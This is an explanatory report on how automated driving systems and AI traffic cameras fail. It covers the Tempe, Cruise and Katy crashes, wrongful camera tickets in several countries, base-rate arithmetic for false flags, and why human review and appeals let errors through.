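Distraction makes silent failures worse. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers doing another task responded more slowly to a silent lane-keeping failure and left the lane more often. Researchers find it hard to test true surprise. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers programmed a simulated car to head for a motorcycle without warning in every automated trial, but they had already told participants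 that the system was still in development and could cause collisions, a warning that car owners do not get before each journey.

Evidence from real roads suggests that dashboards often give no sign of trouble. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. The cars had lane keeping assist and a display showing whether it had detected the lane markings. The researchers compared the display with the driver's steering and with an independent camera system's confidence in the lane markings.

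No recording could show for certain whether the markings were hard to detect at a given moment, so the researchers estimated this from how often the three signals agreed and assumed that the signals' errors were independent. By this estimate, the display reported only 47 per cent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect. In half the periods of low camera confidence, the display never changed to "not detected".

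When the display showed nothing wrong but the independent camera had low confidence and the driver was barely steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 per cent more over the next three seconds than when the display and camera agreed. This suggests that the lack of a warning makes lane-keeping worse, but some of the variation may be measurement error, because the same camera system estimated the car's position and was having trouble with the lane markings at the time.

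### Why supervision gets worse

Bainbridge's concern about systems that rarely need help also applies to cars. Suppose a car needs correcting once every 2,000 kilometres and its owner drives 50 kilometres a day with the system on. The owner has to watch the system for 40 days, on average, between corrections, and few people would stay ready to intervene for that long.

Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, which found that drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to a system. For the European cars that Paula and colleagues discuss, the rules let drivers do this for 15 seconds at a time. The car in the drift example enters the oncoming car's path in less than a seventh of that time.

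Taking over the steering also changes how people use their eyes. When people drive manually, they look where they want to go and their hands follow. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how automatic steering breaks this link between eyes and hands, and cites an experiment in which drivers looked further ahead but steered less steadily after taking over.

Drivers can also be wrong about which functions are active. A car may stop steering but continue to control its speed, and a driver who misses the change on the display will wait for the car to correct its course. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-car tests in which some systems had trouble on sharp bends, where the system could suddenly switch off and the car could leave its lane. In an American survey cited by Paula and colleagues, 90 per cent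 of respondents regularly used a Level 2 system but did not know or understand the limits described in its manual.

Manufacturers use sensors to try to keep drivers attentive. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a touch or a slight twist, and a camera in the cabin can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. These checks can help detect phone use. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel and look straight ahead while thinking about work, and neither sensor can detect whether the driver knows which lane the car is steering toward.

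The best-known case of failed supervision is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It gave an audible warning only 0.2 seconds before hitting her. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

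The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's oversight. The company had cut each car's crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. A fast drift is different because even an attentive driver may react too late.

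### The crash in Katy, Texas

A more recent death shows why it matters to know what the driver was doing as well as whether the system was on. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving. Data from the car showed that he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed. The weather was clear and the road dry.

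The driver's account is harder to verify. He said he turned on the system while changing the music and then "passed out", according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), which also reports that nobody braked in the final minutes. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that his phone contained searches about the system not being aggressive enough. The searches might suggest a reason to press the accelerator, but they do not show what he was doing, or whether he was conscious, in the seconds before the crash.

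Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. The charge has not been proved. Avila's family has sued the driver and Tesla for negligence.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and all aspects of the crash remained under investigation, so The Next Web's summary goes too far in claiming that the agency blamed the driver. The NTSB has not explained why the driver pressed the accelerator, and its preliminary account does not give the steering commands or any warnings before the crash. Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* reports that the agency planned to examine both the driver's engagement and the system's performance, and expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

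The pedal data rule out the possibility that the software accelerated to 70 mph by itself while the driver did nothing. They are consistent with a deliberate act, confusion between the pedals or a medical emergency. The false-braking experiment shows why drivers must be able to override the system with the accelerator, but the car cannot easily detect whether a driver is pressing it on purpose.

### When nobody on board can drive

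A passenger in a driverless car can at most ask it to stop, and the software still controls how and where it does so. Remote staff can often see through the car's cameras and speak to people nearby. They may advise the car without steering it, for example by suggesting a route round an obstacle. This can help when the car is waiting for an answer, but it is little use in an emergency that lasts two seconds.

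On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crossing against the signal and stopped in the lane next to a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi had no one on board, and its remote assistance staff were in Arizona. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

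| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian entered the crossing while the robotaxi was accelerating towards it |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commanded steering and braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stopped, with her underneath |
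| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and sound |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Before it hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi wrongly kept moving. It accelerated while she was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. It did not slow down when the Nissan hit her, and it sped up slightly when she entered its lane, although immediate braking at that point would still have avoided contact.

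The car should not have pulled over after the impact, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. It stopped early only because a wheel began to slip against the pedestrian's body. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The technical investigation accepted that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

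Stopping can also cause harm. The robotaxi's final stop left a tyre on at least one of her legs, and stopping in traffic can endanger people elsewhere. Robotaxis had already blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until the system has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under the car.

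Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company said the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Staying still would have been the right response in that case, but the same rule could be wrong after a light bump on a railway crossing.

The remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging, and faster staff would not have made much difference. The robotaxi started moving again one-twentieth of a second after it stopped, and was already pulling over by the time the staff connected. Anyone watching would then have had about four seconds to understand a slightly delayed picture and send a command, if the system accepted one. Koopman argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps the first impact too.

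It is still unclear what the staff knew that evening. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation that includes interview notes. In them, one remote operator described seeing the "ped flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the robotaxi was already pulling over. The law firm could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the inquiry never established exactly what the team saw. Koopman thinks the staff knew about the dragging almost at once. Apart from what a contractor had recorded at the scene, the law firm found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the remote staff were also contractors.

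### What police and fire crews can do

An officer can tell a driver to move a car that is blocking a fire engine, but if the car is empty, the officer first has to reach someone at the company, as the officer in Phoenix did through the Waymo car itself. The San Francisco crews used the same kind of connection after the Cruise crash, but they needed the robotaxi to stay where it was while they freed the woman underneath.

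The crew arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff not to move the car. The car stayed still, so remote assistance was useful once events had slowed down. But the crew had no driver to watch and had to trust someone in another state to keep the car still. Before working under a driverless car, a crew needs to know that the software cannot move it again, and a promise from someone who can only advise the software may not be enough.

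If the car has to move, the crew may have to wait. Remote staff can try to guide it away, but if it does not respond, someone has to come and recover it. Cruise kept support workers in the city to do this, and the first of them reached the scene 10 to 15 minutes after the crash. That is a long delay for a fire engine stuck behind the car, even though it would be quick for a breakdown service.

Emergency crews also depend on someone reporting the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still classed it as a minor collision, based on information from the remote assistance staff.

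## How traffic cameras issue wrong tickets

A driver who gets a wrong ticket has weeks to respond, far longer than a driver whose car is drifting over the centre line. But by the time the letter arrives, the supposed offence has passed through a camera and several databases, and often a human reviewer has approved it. The mistake may have happened at any of these stages.

### From the road to the letter

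A typical system goes through eight stages, although the order varies:

1. A radar, a sensor in the road or the camera's own software detects a vehicle and starts a record.
2. The system measures the vehicle's speed or photographs it, or both.
3. For offences such as holding a phone, recognition software decides what the photograph shows.
4. Other software reads the number plate.
5. The system looks up which rule applied at that place and time, for example the speed limit on the sign.
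6. It searches a vehicle register for the owner.
7. It calculates the fine.
8. It produces a notice, which the authority or its contractor sends to the owner.

Many authorities also have a person check the record before the notice goes out.

Colorado's roadworks cameras read each vehicle's plate when it enters the work zone and again when it leaves, Jennerjahn reports in *CDOT begins mailing $75 tickets to drivers caught speeding by new cameras*. The system divides the distance by the travel time to get an average speed, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Speeding drops up to 92% in Colorado work zones*. If the average is at least 10 mph over the limit, the registered owner gets a $75 fine, even if someone else was driving. The owner has 45 days to pay or appeal.

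Even this short calculation depends on two clocks agreeing. Suppose the cameras are 1.5 miles apart, the limit is 50 mph and a car takes 95 seconds. Its average speed is

1.5 ÷ 95 × 3,600 ≈ 57 mph,

which is too low for a fine. If the exit camera's clock is five seconds behind the entry camera's, the system records 90 seconds and calculates 60 mph, which is enough for one. Both photographs would be sharp and both plates correct, and every other car in the zone would get the same five-second error.

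Wrong or invalid tickets fall into five groups, according to what went wrong.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Did the recipient commit the offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Software misreads the picture or the plate | No |
| Context | The system compares a correct measurement with the wrong limit, place or time | Usually not |
| Owner lookup | The register has an old owner or address | No, or the notice never arrives |
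| Calculation | The system charges the wrong amount | Yes |
| Evidence | The authority lacks a test, certificate or document that the law requires | Probably, but it cannot prove this in the required way |

Only recognition errors and some context errors are false positives, meaning cases that the system flags as an offence when there is none.

### Hands, seat belts and T-shirts

Plate-reading software finds a region that looks like a plate and chooses the most likely character for each position. If it read each character correctly 99.5 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would read all seven characters of a British plate correctly 0.995⁷ ≈ 96.6 per cent of the time, and misread about one plate in 30. Many of these misreadings would match no registered vehicle, and checking the make and colour against the register could catch others.

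That comparison would have helped a driver in Surrey who, British media reported in 2021, was fined for using a bus lane in Bath. The photograph showed a pedestrian in a T-shirt with "KNITTER" on it, which the system had read as the driver's number plate, KN19 TER. Modern British plates have two letters, two digits and three more letters. Software designed for this pattern may read an I in the third position as a 1, so a rule that normally improves plate reading could have made this mistake more likely.

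In 2018 police in Ningbo, China, acknowledged a similar mistake. Their system for catching jaywalkers had picked out the face of Dong Mingzhu, a prominent businesswoman, from an advertisement on a passing bus. The system recognised her correctly but did not check that the face belonged to a person in the road, just as the British system had not checked that the characters belonged to a car.

Phone and seat belt violations are harder for cameras to detect because the evidence is inside the car. A Dutch driver told reporters in 2024 that he was fined for holding a phone after a camera photographed him scratching his head. This is his own account, but the mistake is plausible because a hand beside the head has much the same outline with or without a phone in it.

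Greece began using AI cameras in Athens in 2026 and soon had disputes over wrong tickets. *Ερωτήματα για την αξιοπιστία των «έξυπνων» καμερών* (2026), an article on the cameras' reliability in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, quotes the transport engineer Stavros Konstantinidis, who considers speeding and red-light offences easier to detect than anything inside the car. A driver who touches his face may seem to be on the phone. Shadows can hide a seat belt, and a black belt is hard to see against black clothes.

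An Athens driver received a €350 fine and a one-month licence suspension for not wearing a seat belt, according to Ta Nea's *Τα πρώτα προβλήματα με τις κλήσεις από τις «έξυπνες» κάμερες* (2026). He said he had been wearing it and marked where he thought it was visible in the photograph. He also said that most of the area where it should have appeared was dark, and that the ticket showed the wrong time. His objection was still pending in May.

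Sunlight causes some of these problems. Proto Thema's *Ο... ήλιος, οι σκιές και οι ενστάσεις μπλοκάρουν τις «έξυπνες» κάμερες* describes glare at midday and shadows in the afternoon, depending on which way a camera faces. In some pictures nobody could see through the windscreen, and in others the plate was unreadable. Engineers were still adjusting the cameras after the first tickets went out. They also had to teach the software to distinguish drivers who ran a red light from those who got stuck in traffic just past the light.

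Proto Thema reports that the Greek authorities had issued 2,453 digital tickets since March, received 420 objections and upheld 52. The 52 are 2.1 per cent of the tickets and 12.4 per cent of the objections, but neither percentage is an error rate, because many people with wrong tickets may have paid without objecting and some objections may still have been open. Seventeen of the 52 succeeded because the recorded time did not match, a problem unrelated to recognising a phone or a seat belt, and twelve because the details in the picture were unclear.

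To Pontiki cites a much worse figure from the broadcaster MEGA, which reported that only 400 of 5,500 tickets were correct, while 1,300 for phone use were wrong and 3,800 for speeding were rejected. That would be a failure rate of about 93 per cent. MEGA may have been counting the cameras' records before human review, which would explain much of the gap. A Greek news item from September, *«Σβήσανε» 21.073 κλήσεις από τις κάμερες*, reports that reviewers had rejected more than 21,000 records before they reached drivers. Police sources told Ta Nea that rechecks of the video often fail to confirm the original flag. None of these reports shows how many tickets were wrong after review.

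### Why a good detector can be wrong so often

A detector can be right about almost every vehicle and still produce a large share of false flags, because most drivers are not committing an offence. Suppose one million vehicles pass a camera and 1 per cent of their drivers are holding a phone. The detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic:

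- True flags: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- False flags: 990,000 × 0.005 = 4,950
- Share of flags that are wrong: 4,950 ÷ 14,450 ≈ 34 per cent

The detector has classified about 99.5 per cent of all vehicles correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though a third of the detector's flags are wrong.

Now suppose human reviewers check every flag and approve all the true ones. If they remove 95 per cent of the false flags, about 248 remain, and about 2.5 per cent of the fines (248 of 9,748) are wrong. If they remove only 70 per cent, 1,485 remain, about six times as many, and 13.5 per cent of the fines are wrong.

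The result also depends on how many drivers offend. The Colorado Department of Transportation reports that excessive speeding fell by 92 per cent in one of its work zones after enforcement began. If phone use in the example fell by the same percentage, only 800 drivers per million would offend.

| Offenders per million vehicles | True flags | False flags | Wrong flags | Wrong fines if reviewers remove 95% of false flags | Wrong fines if they remove 70% |
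|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 4,750 | 9% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 34% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| 800 | 760 | 4,996 | 87% | 25% | 66% |

The number of false flags hardly changes between the rows, but the true flags almost disappear. If a camera gets drivers to stop offending, a larger share of its fines will therefore be wrong than when it was new, unless the detector or the reviewers improve. A test from the first few weeks, when many drivers are still offending, will understate the later share of wrong fines.

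This calculation works for recognition errors, which affect scattered drivers. But if the speed limit in a camera's settings is too low, the camera wrongly flags every driver whose speed falls between that limit and the real one, and a reviewer looking at the photographs has no reason to object.

### The right speed and the wrong limit

On 30 October 2025, a contractor replaced hardware for three speed cameras on Singapore's Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway and set their limit to 70 km/h instead of 80. The police issued 1,523 wrong tickets before 8 December, as The Straits Times reports in *TP to void demerit points, refund motorists after over 1,500 speeding tickets*. The wrong limit could have caused these tickets even if the cameras measured every speed accurately. The police discovered the error in a routine audit in mid-December, cancelled the penalty points and refunded the fines. They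 then checked every other speed camera on the island.

A speed camera outside a middle school in Alexandria, Virginia, should have issued tickets only while lights were flashing at arrival and dismissal times. Because of a programming fault, it also issued 115 tickets outside those hours between 18 August and 26 February, according to FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria police to refund, dismiss tickets after speed camera error*. The police dismissed the tickets and refunded payments automatically.

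The camera had issued 6,977 tickets in about six months in 2023 and 2024. If it was equally busy during the fault, only about one ticket in 60 was wrong, too few to stand out in the monthly totals. Simply comparing each ticket's time with the school's timetable would have found all the wrong tickets. An audit found no problems with the city's other 11 school cameras. Officials planned to have schedule changes confirmed in writing and to introduce regular audits and independent checks.

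Officials can also enter a temporary speed limit too early or too late. Some drivers on Interstate 25 in Colorado wrongly received tickets because an administrative error gave a reduced speed limit the wrong start date (McBride, 2026, *Drivers ticketed due to administrative error in I-25 construction zone speed limit*).

### England's variable speed limits

A speed camera needs only one correct setting where the limit is fixed. On England's busiest motorways, however, electronic signs change the limit during the day to smooth traffic, and the camera has to use the limit that each driver could see. A camera that lags behind its sign can produce a wrong record even if both devices are configured as intended.

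The system that failed is called HADECS3X. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* explains that a separate traffic system, MIDAS, changed the limits on the signs, and that the camera needed about 17.33 seconds to register a change. If the limit changed and then changed back within that time, the camera could keep using the wrong limit. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*, from January 2026, had reported a delay of about ten seconds.

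Suppose a sign changes from 40 mph to 60 while the camera still uses the 40 mph limit. A driver who passes at 55 is 5 mph under the displayed limit, but the camera records them as 15 mph over. At that speed, a car covers about 425 metres during a 17.33-second delay, so any car within that distance of the camera when the sign changed could pass it before it switched to the new limit.

The delay could also help drivers. If the sign dropped from 60 to 40 while the camera was still set to 60, someone driving at 55 would break the limit without triggering the camera. A short delay after a drop is fair because drivers need time to slow down safely, but that reason doesn't apply when the limit rises.

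Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) summarises the independent review led by Tracy Westall, a non-executive director of the Department for Transport. The review traced the errors to rapid changes in the displayed limit. One driver's dashcam had recorded a sign that did not match the camera's record, and the review found that the fault might have stayed hidden without this footage. Most drivers have no such footage and could offer only their memory of a sign that changed seconds later.

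On 25 January 2025, Avon and Somerset police told National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's main roads, about a possible problem on the M5 motorway. The company informed the Department for Transport on 10 September, according to *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament by the minister, Lightwood. On 17 October, almost nine months after the police's first warning, National Highways executives told the camera supplier to stop sending data from the variable-limit cameras to the police, according to the department's *Independent review on the National Highways NH speeding enforcement issue*.

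The public learned of the fault in December. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) put the number of wrong activations at about 2,650 since 2021, or fewer than two a day. An activation is only a camera record. The Independent's *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers fined incorrectly since 2021* reports that the police do not act on every activation, so fewer people were fined than there were activations, though headlines described thousands of wrong fines.

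The same cameras recorded about 6 million activations in that period, so the errors made up about 0.04 per cent. This rate is a fair measure of the fault's overall scale, but a much poorer measure of the risk to a driver who passed just as a limit was changing, because the total includes activations from long periods when the limit stayed the same.

Beyond the 2,650 records, police forces cancelled speed awareness courses for tens of thousands of people. Drivers in England can often take these courses instead of a fine and penalty points, and many of those affected had presumably been speeding. The Department for Transport also extended the search back to 2019, when the upgrade that introduced the fault began. National Highways promised refunds and the removal of points, but these do not undo all the effects. Auto Express asked about higher insurance premiums and driving bans and was told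 that this was under investigation (*Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*).

The cameras seemed likely to return after the Home Office approved a fix for the original fault, but further testing revealed a second possible problem with how they activated. National Highways estimated that the circumstances needed to cause this problem had a probability of no more than 0.1 per cent, and there was no evidence that it had affected a real driver.

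On 17 November 2026 the government announced that the Home Office had withdrawn the HADECS3X cameras' type approval, an official status that makes it easier to use their data as evidence in court. The police had stopped receiving that data 13 months earlier. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that the Home Office did not expect a satisfactory solution in any reasonable time. Jervis's *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (2026) describes the cameras as effectively unusable for catching speeding drivers.

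In December 2025 Auto Express wrote that the 154 cameras included every variable-limit camera on the motorways concerned, but a year later it reported that they were 154 out of 400 cameras. The 154 cameras covered an estimated 10 per cent of the main roads that National Highways runs, or 0.2 per cent of all roads in England.

National Highways is also ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility. It has arranged extra patrols and will use other cameras to identify offenders. Withdrawing approval was a strict response, since the second fault may never have harmed anyone. But the first fault went unnoticed for years while the authorities were just as confident in the equipment. The Westall review found ten missed opportunities to respond sooner.

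### A valid ticket with a doubled fine

Verra Mobility also supplies the speed cameras in Colorado Springs, where a different kind of error occurred in 2026. *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update* (Blyn, 2026) reports that the company's update changed internal codes for the places where the city uses its two mobile camera vehicles. After the update on 21 July, 2,764 speeding tickets carried a fine of $80 instead of $40.

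KOAA, a local television station, reports that the police reviewed the tickets and found that all 2,764 drivers had been speeding. The tickets had the correct speed, plate and limit, but the wrong fine. The affected places included neighbourhood streets and parks. The codes may have marked them as zones where fines double, but in their published explanation the police say only that the codes changed.

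The fault affected 34 of the system's 1,212 locations, or 2.8 per cent. A tester who checked ten random locations after the update would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a faulty one. Comparing the fine at every location before and after the update would have found all 34, since nobody had meant to change the amounts.

Police staff noticed the error on 1 September, when they were reviewing tickets and found one for $80 that should have been $40. By then about 700 people had paid. They were due refunds of $40 each, about $28,000 in total, and the city corrected the amounts for everyone else. An $80 fine looks normal to someone who does not know the city's standard fines, and a driver who knows he was speeding has little reason to question the ticket.

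### When the authority cannot prove the offence

Several large ticket cancellations reported in autumn 2026 had little to do with bad measurements. In Ireland, the police had withdrawn 2,785 speeding fines for detections made by two fixed cameras between December 2024 and June 2025. The Irish Times' *Annual revenue for GoSafe speed camera operator surges towards €30m* (2026) gives the causes, based on a report by the state auditor.

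The first camera, in County Mayo, worked properly but had no valid calibration certificate for almost eight weeks, during which it recorded 1,871 speeding cases. The certificate proves that someone has checked the device against a known standard. Dagens PS's *Missen*, a Swedish article, reports that the operator had installed the new camera without certifying it, and that 800 of the drivers had already paid and received penalty points.

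The second, in County Kilkenny, recorded 914 cases in a month, but the notices named the wrong townland, a small Irish land division. According to Dagens PS, local media blamed a mistake in entering the location. A wrong place name makes a ticket harder to check, although the speed measurements were again not in doubt. The police refunded the 208 drivers who had paid.

In Colorado, the authorities moved a work zone and its cameras as roadworks on Interstate 25 progressed, but did not update the zone's official boundaries, according to Focus FM's *Φιάσκο με τις κάμερες* (2026), a Greek radio station's article about the case. The signs were in place and the cameras recorded speeds normally, but the authorities still cancelled thousands of fines, worth nearly €1 million in total, and promised automatic refunds by post. This seems to be a separate mistake from the wrong start date that McBride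 describes, although both concern work zones on the same motorway.

The largest of these cases was in South Australia, where police withdrew 8,383 fines worth about A$4.7 million because of a dispute over when cameras had to be tested. Head Topics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million* reports that the state's traffic regulations allowed police to test a mobile camera on the day of use or the day before, but the Australian Standard required a test run at the start of each operation. Police had to meet that standard to get a certificate that courts would accept.

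The mismatch came to light through a court case against a motorcyclist whom a camera had allegedly recorded at 168 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Prosecutors withdrew the case on 28 October 2026, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (*Hủy hơn 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì sai quy trình vận hành*). The police changed their procedure the next afternoon and dropped 13 other court cases.

South Australian police withdrew 8,383 unpaid fines because of a problem with routine camera tests. They insist that the cameras were accurate and say that staff did the tests during operations instead of before them. A test during an operation is reasonable evidence that a camera was working that day, so there is no good reason to count these fines as false positives. Another 70,184 people whose tickets were affected by the same problem had already paid, and they will not get refunds. Ireland refunded drivers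 in the same position.

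## Why human review and appeal let wrong tickets through

In 2024, cameras on New York City buses led to about 3,800 wrong tickets for blocking bus lanes, although the city says a person reviews every ticket. More than 870 of the vehicles were legally parked. These figures are from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, as reported in NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*.

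### New York's bus cameras

Hayden AI, a start-up, supplies the cameras, which sit behind a bus's windscreen and record vehicles stopped in the bus lane. Drivers may stop there briefly to let passengers in or out, so one sighting is not enough for a ticket. According to the city Department of Transportation's report *New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (2024), two buses must record the same vehicle in the same place at least five minutes apart. The camera contractor and the department's staff then review the recordings.

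The system's settings were wrong in two ways. Its map left out stretches of legal parking that interrupt the bus lane along the M79 route. The system also issued fines on the M79 and Bx35 routes during what should have been a 60-day warning period. The second mistake accounted for about 3,000 of the tickets, according to Rose (2025) in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*.

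The two-bus rule did not protect against either mistake. A legally parked car usually stays for more than five minutes, so a second bus will confirm what the first one recorded. Both buses also relied on the same faulty map, which makes this a common-cause failure.

A reviewer saw video of a real vehicle with a readable plate in a place the system treated as a bus lane. The video could not show that the route was still in its warning period. The tickets for legally parked cars are harder to explain. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, told NBC New York that the photograph on his ticket showed him "literally before the line" where the bus lane began. A reviewer who looked for the line could have rejected that ticket, but one who checked only for a stationary car and a legible plate would have approved it. The department declined to say how its reviewers had missed these cases.

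George Han, a dermatologist, received about a dozen of the tickets, three of them on one day. He contested them at first, with little success, and then went to the local NBC station. After the station reported the story, he received a flurry of letters apologising for the tickets. The MTA cancelled all 3,800 and promised refunds. Hayden AI told Rose that the problem was with the configuration, not the AI. That seems right, since the cameras had found real parked cars, but it made no difference to the people fined. By July 2026 the programme covered 63 routes and more than 1,900 buses, according to CBS News' *MTA cracking down on bus lane violators with more camera fines*.

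### Why reviewers approve wrong cases

Reviewers see the images the software selected and the place, time and rule it attached to them. Even if the rule is wrong, the images may clearly show a violation of it.

They may also have very little time. New York's traffic cameras of all kinds produce more than 40,000 violations a day, and the city would not tell NBC New York how many people review them. At 30 seconds each, 40,000 cases take

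40,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 333 hours,

or about 42 eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Five minutes each, which might be enough to look up the signs on the street, would take more than 400 shifts.

Even with enough time, people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch gauges and respond to events in a simplified flight task. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it missed six events and gave wrong advice on six others, while the gauges were always correct. Students without the aid caught 97 per cent of the six events it missed, compared with 59 per cent for students with it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

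Professional training reduces the effect but does not remove it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
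|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Most of the radiologists gave wrong answers when the suggestion was wrong, even though they had the whole X-ray in front of them. The study was small, and grading an X-ray is harder than checking a parked car. But unlike the radiologists, a ticket reviewer often lacks the information that would expose the error.

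Reviewers do catch errors when the evidence is visible and they have a reason to look for it. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance, and those participants made fewer automation-bias errors. New York's reviewers also reject many records. In 2022 and 2023 the bus cameras recorded about 500,700 possible violations, and the city sent notices for fewer than half of them (229,442). The department's examples of records without a confirmed violation include blurred images and emergency vehicles, both of which a reviewer can see on the screen.

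Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Buffalo, New York, cameras record drivers who pass stopped school buses. The company BusPatrol checks each recording three times and the city then checks it again, according to WKBW's *Buffalo school bus stop-arm cameras boost safety, bring in millions*. With four checks that each caught 70 per cent of wrong cases, fewer than 1 per cent would get through if the checks were independent, but 30 per cent would get through if they all missed the same cases. One Buffalo driver, who supports the cameras, contested her ticket, saying the video showed she had already passed the bus when its red lights came on. BusPatrol acknowledges that human error is possible but calls such problems rare.

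Money can also discourage careful review. A contractor that earns a share of each fine loses income whenever its staff reject a ticket. Authorities can have a similar interest. Buffalo's general fund receives 40 per cent of the revenue from its $250 bus fines. In Rockland County, north of New York City, 14 locations produced 2,374 school bus citations in 2025. Critics there argue that the income gives the county less reason to lower speed limits or add warning signs, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Nixon, Peabody Withdraws From County FOIL Case* (2026). This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that reviewers approve bad tickets. NBC describes Hayden AI's $83 million contract in New York City as one to install and maintain cameras, so payment by the ticket is not an obvious explanation for what went wrong there.

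### What a driver has to do to appeal

A New York notice gives the date, time and place, a photograph, and a link and PIN to watch the video. This is more than many authorities provide. The owner has 30 days to pay the fine or dispute it. The Department of Finance, which collects the city's fines, also decides the disputes.

The city has to prove the violation, but New York's traffic law accepts a sworn certificate from someone who has inspected the images as sufficient proof unless the driver rebuts it. The reviewer's approval therefore becomes part of the evidence against the driver, and a careless review makes the appeal harder to win.

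The driver then needs evidence of an ordinary moment days or weeks earlier. City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists the accepted defences for bus stop violations, including briefly picking up or dropping off passengers, a sudden breakdown and a medical emergency, all of which require evidence. Few drivers collect evidence while letting a passenger out. *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva, 2026) describes a Los Angeles couple who argue that their dashcam video shows them turning into a garage. Without the video, they would have only their own account to set against the city's pictures.

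Discounts for early payment make an appeal riskier. English councils commonly halve a bus lane penalty if the owner pays within 14 days. Suppose the penalty is £70, or £35 with the discount, and a driver who appeals and loses must pay the full amount. If the chance of winning is p, the expected cost of appealing is £70 × (1 − p), which is below £35 only when p is above 50 per cent. If the driver also values the time spent on the appeal at £15, p must exceed about 71 per cent. A driver who is certain of being innocent but sees only a 60 per cent chance of winning is then better off paying. Some councils offer the discount again after rejecting an early challenge, which removes much of the pressure to pay.

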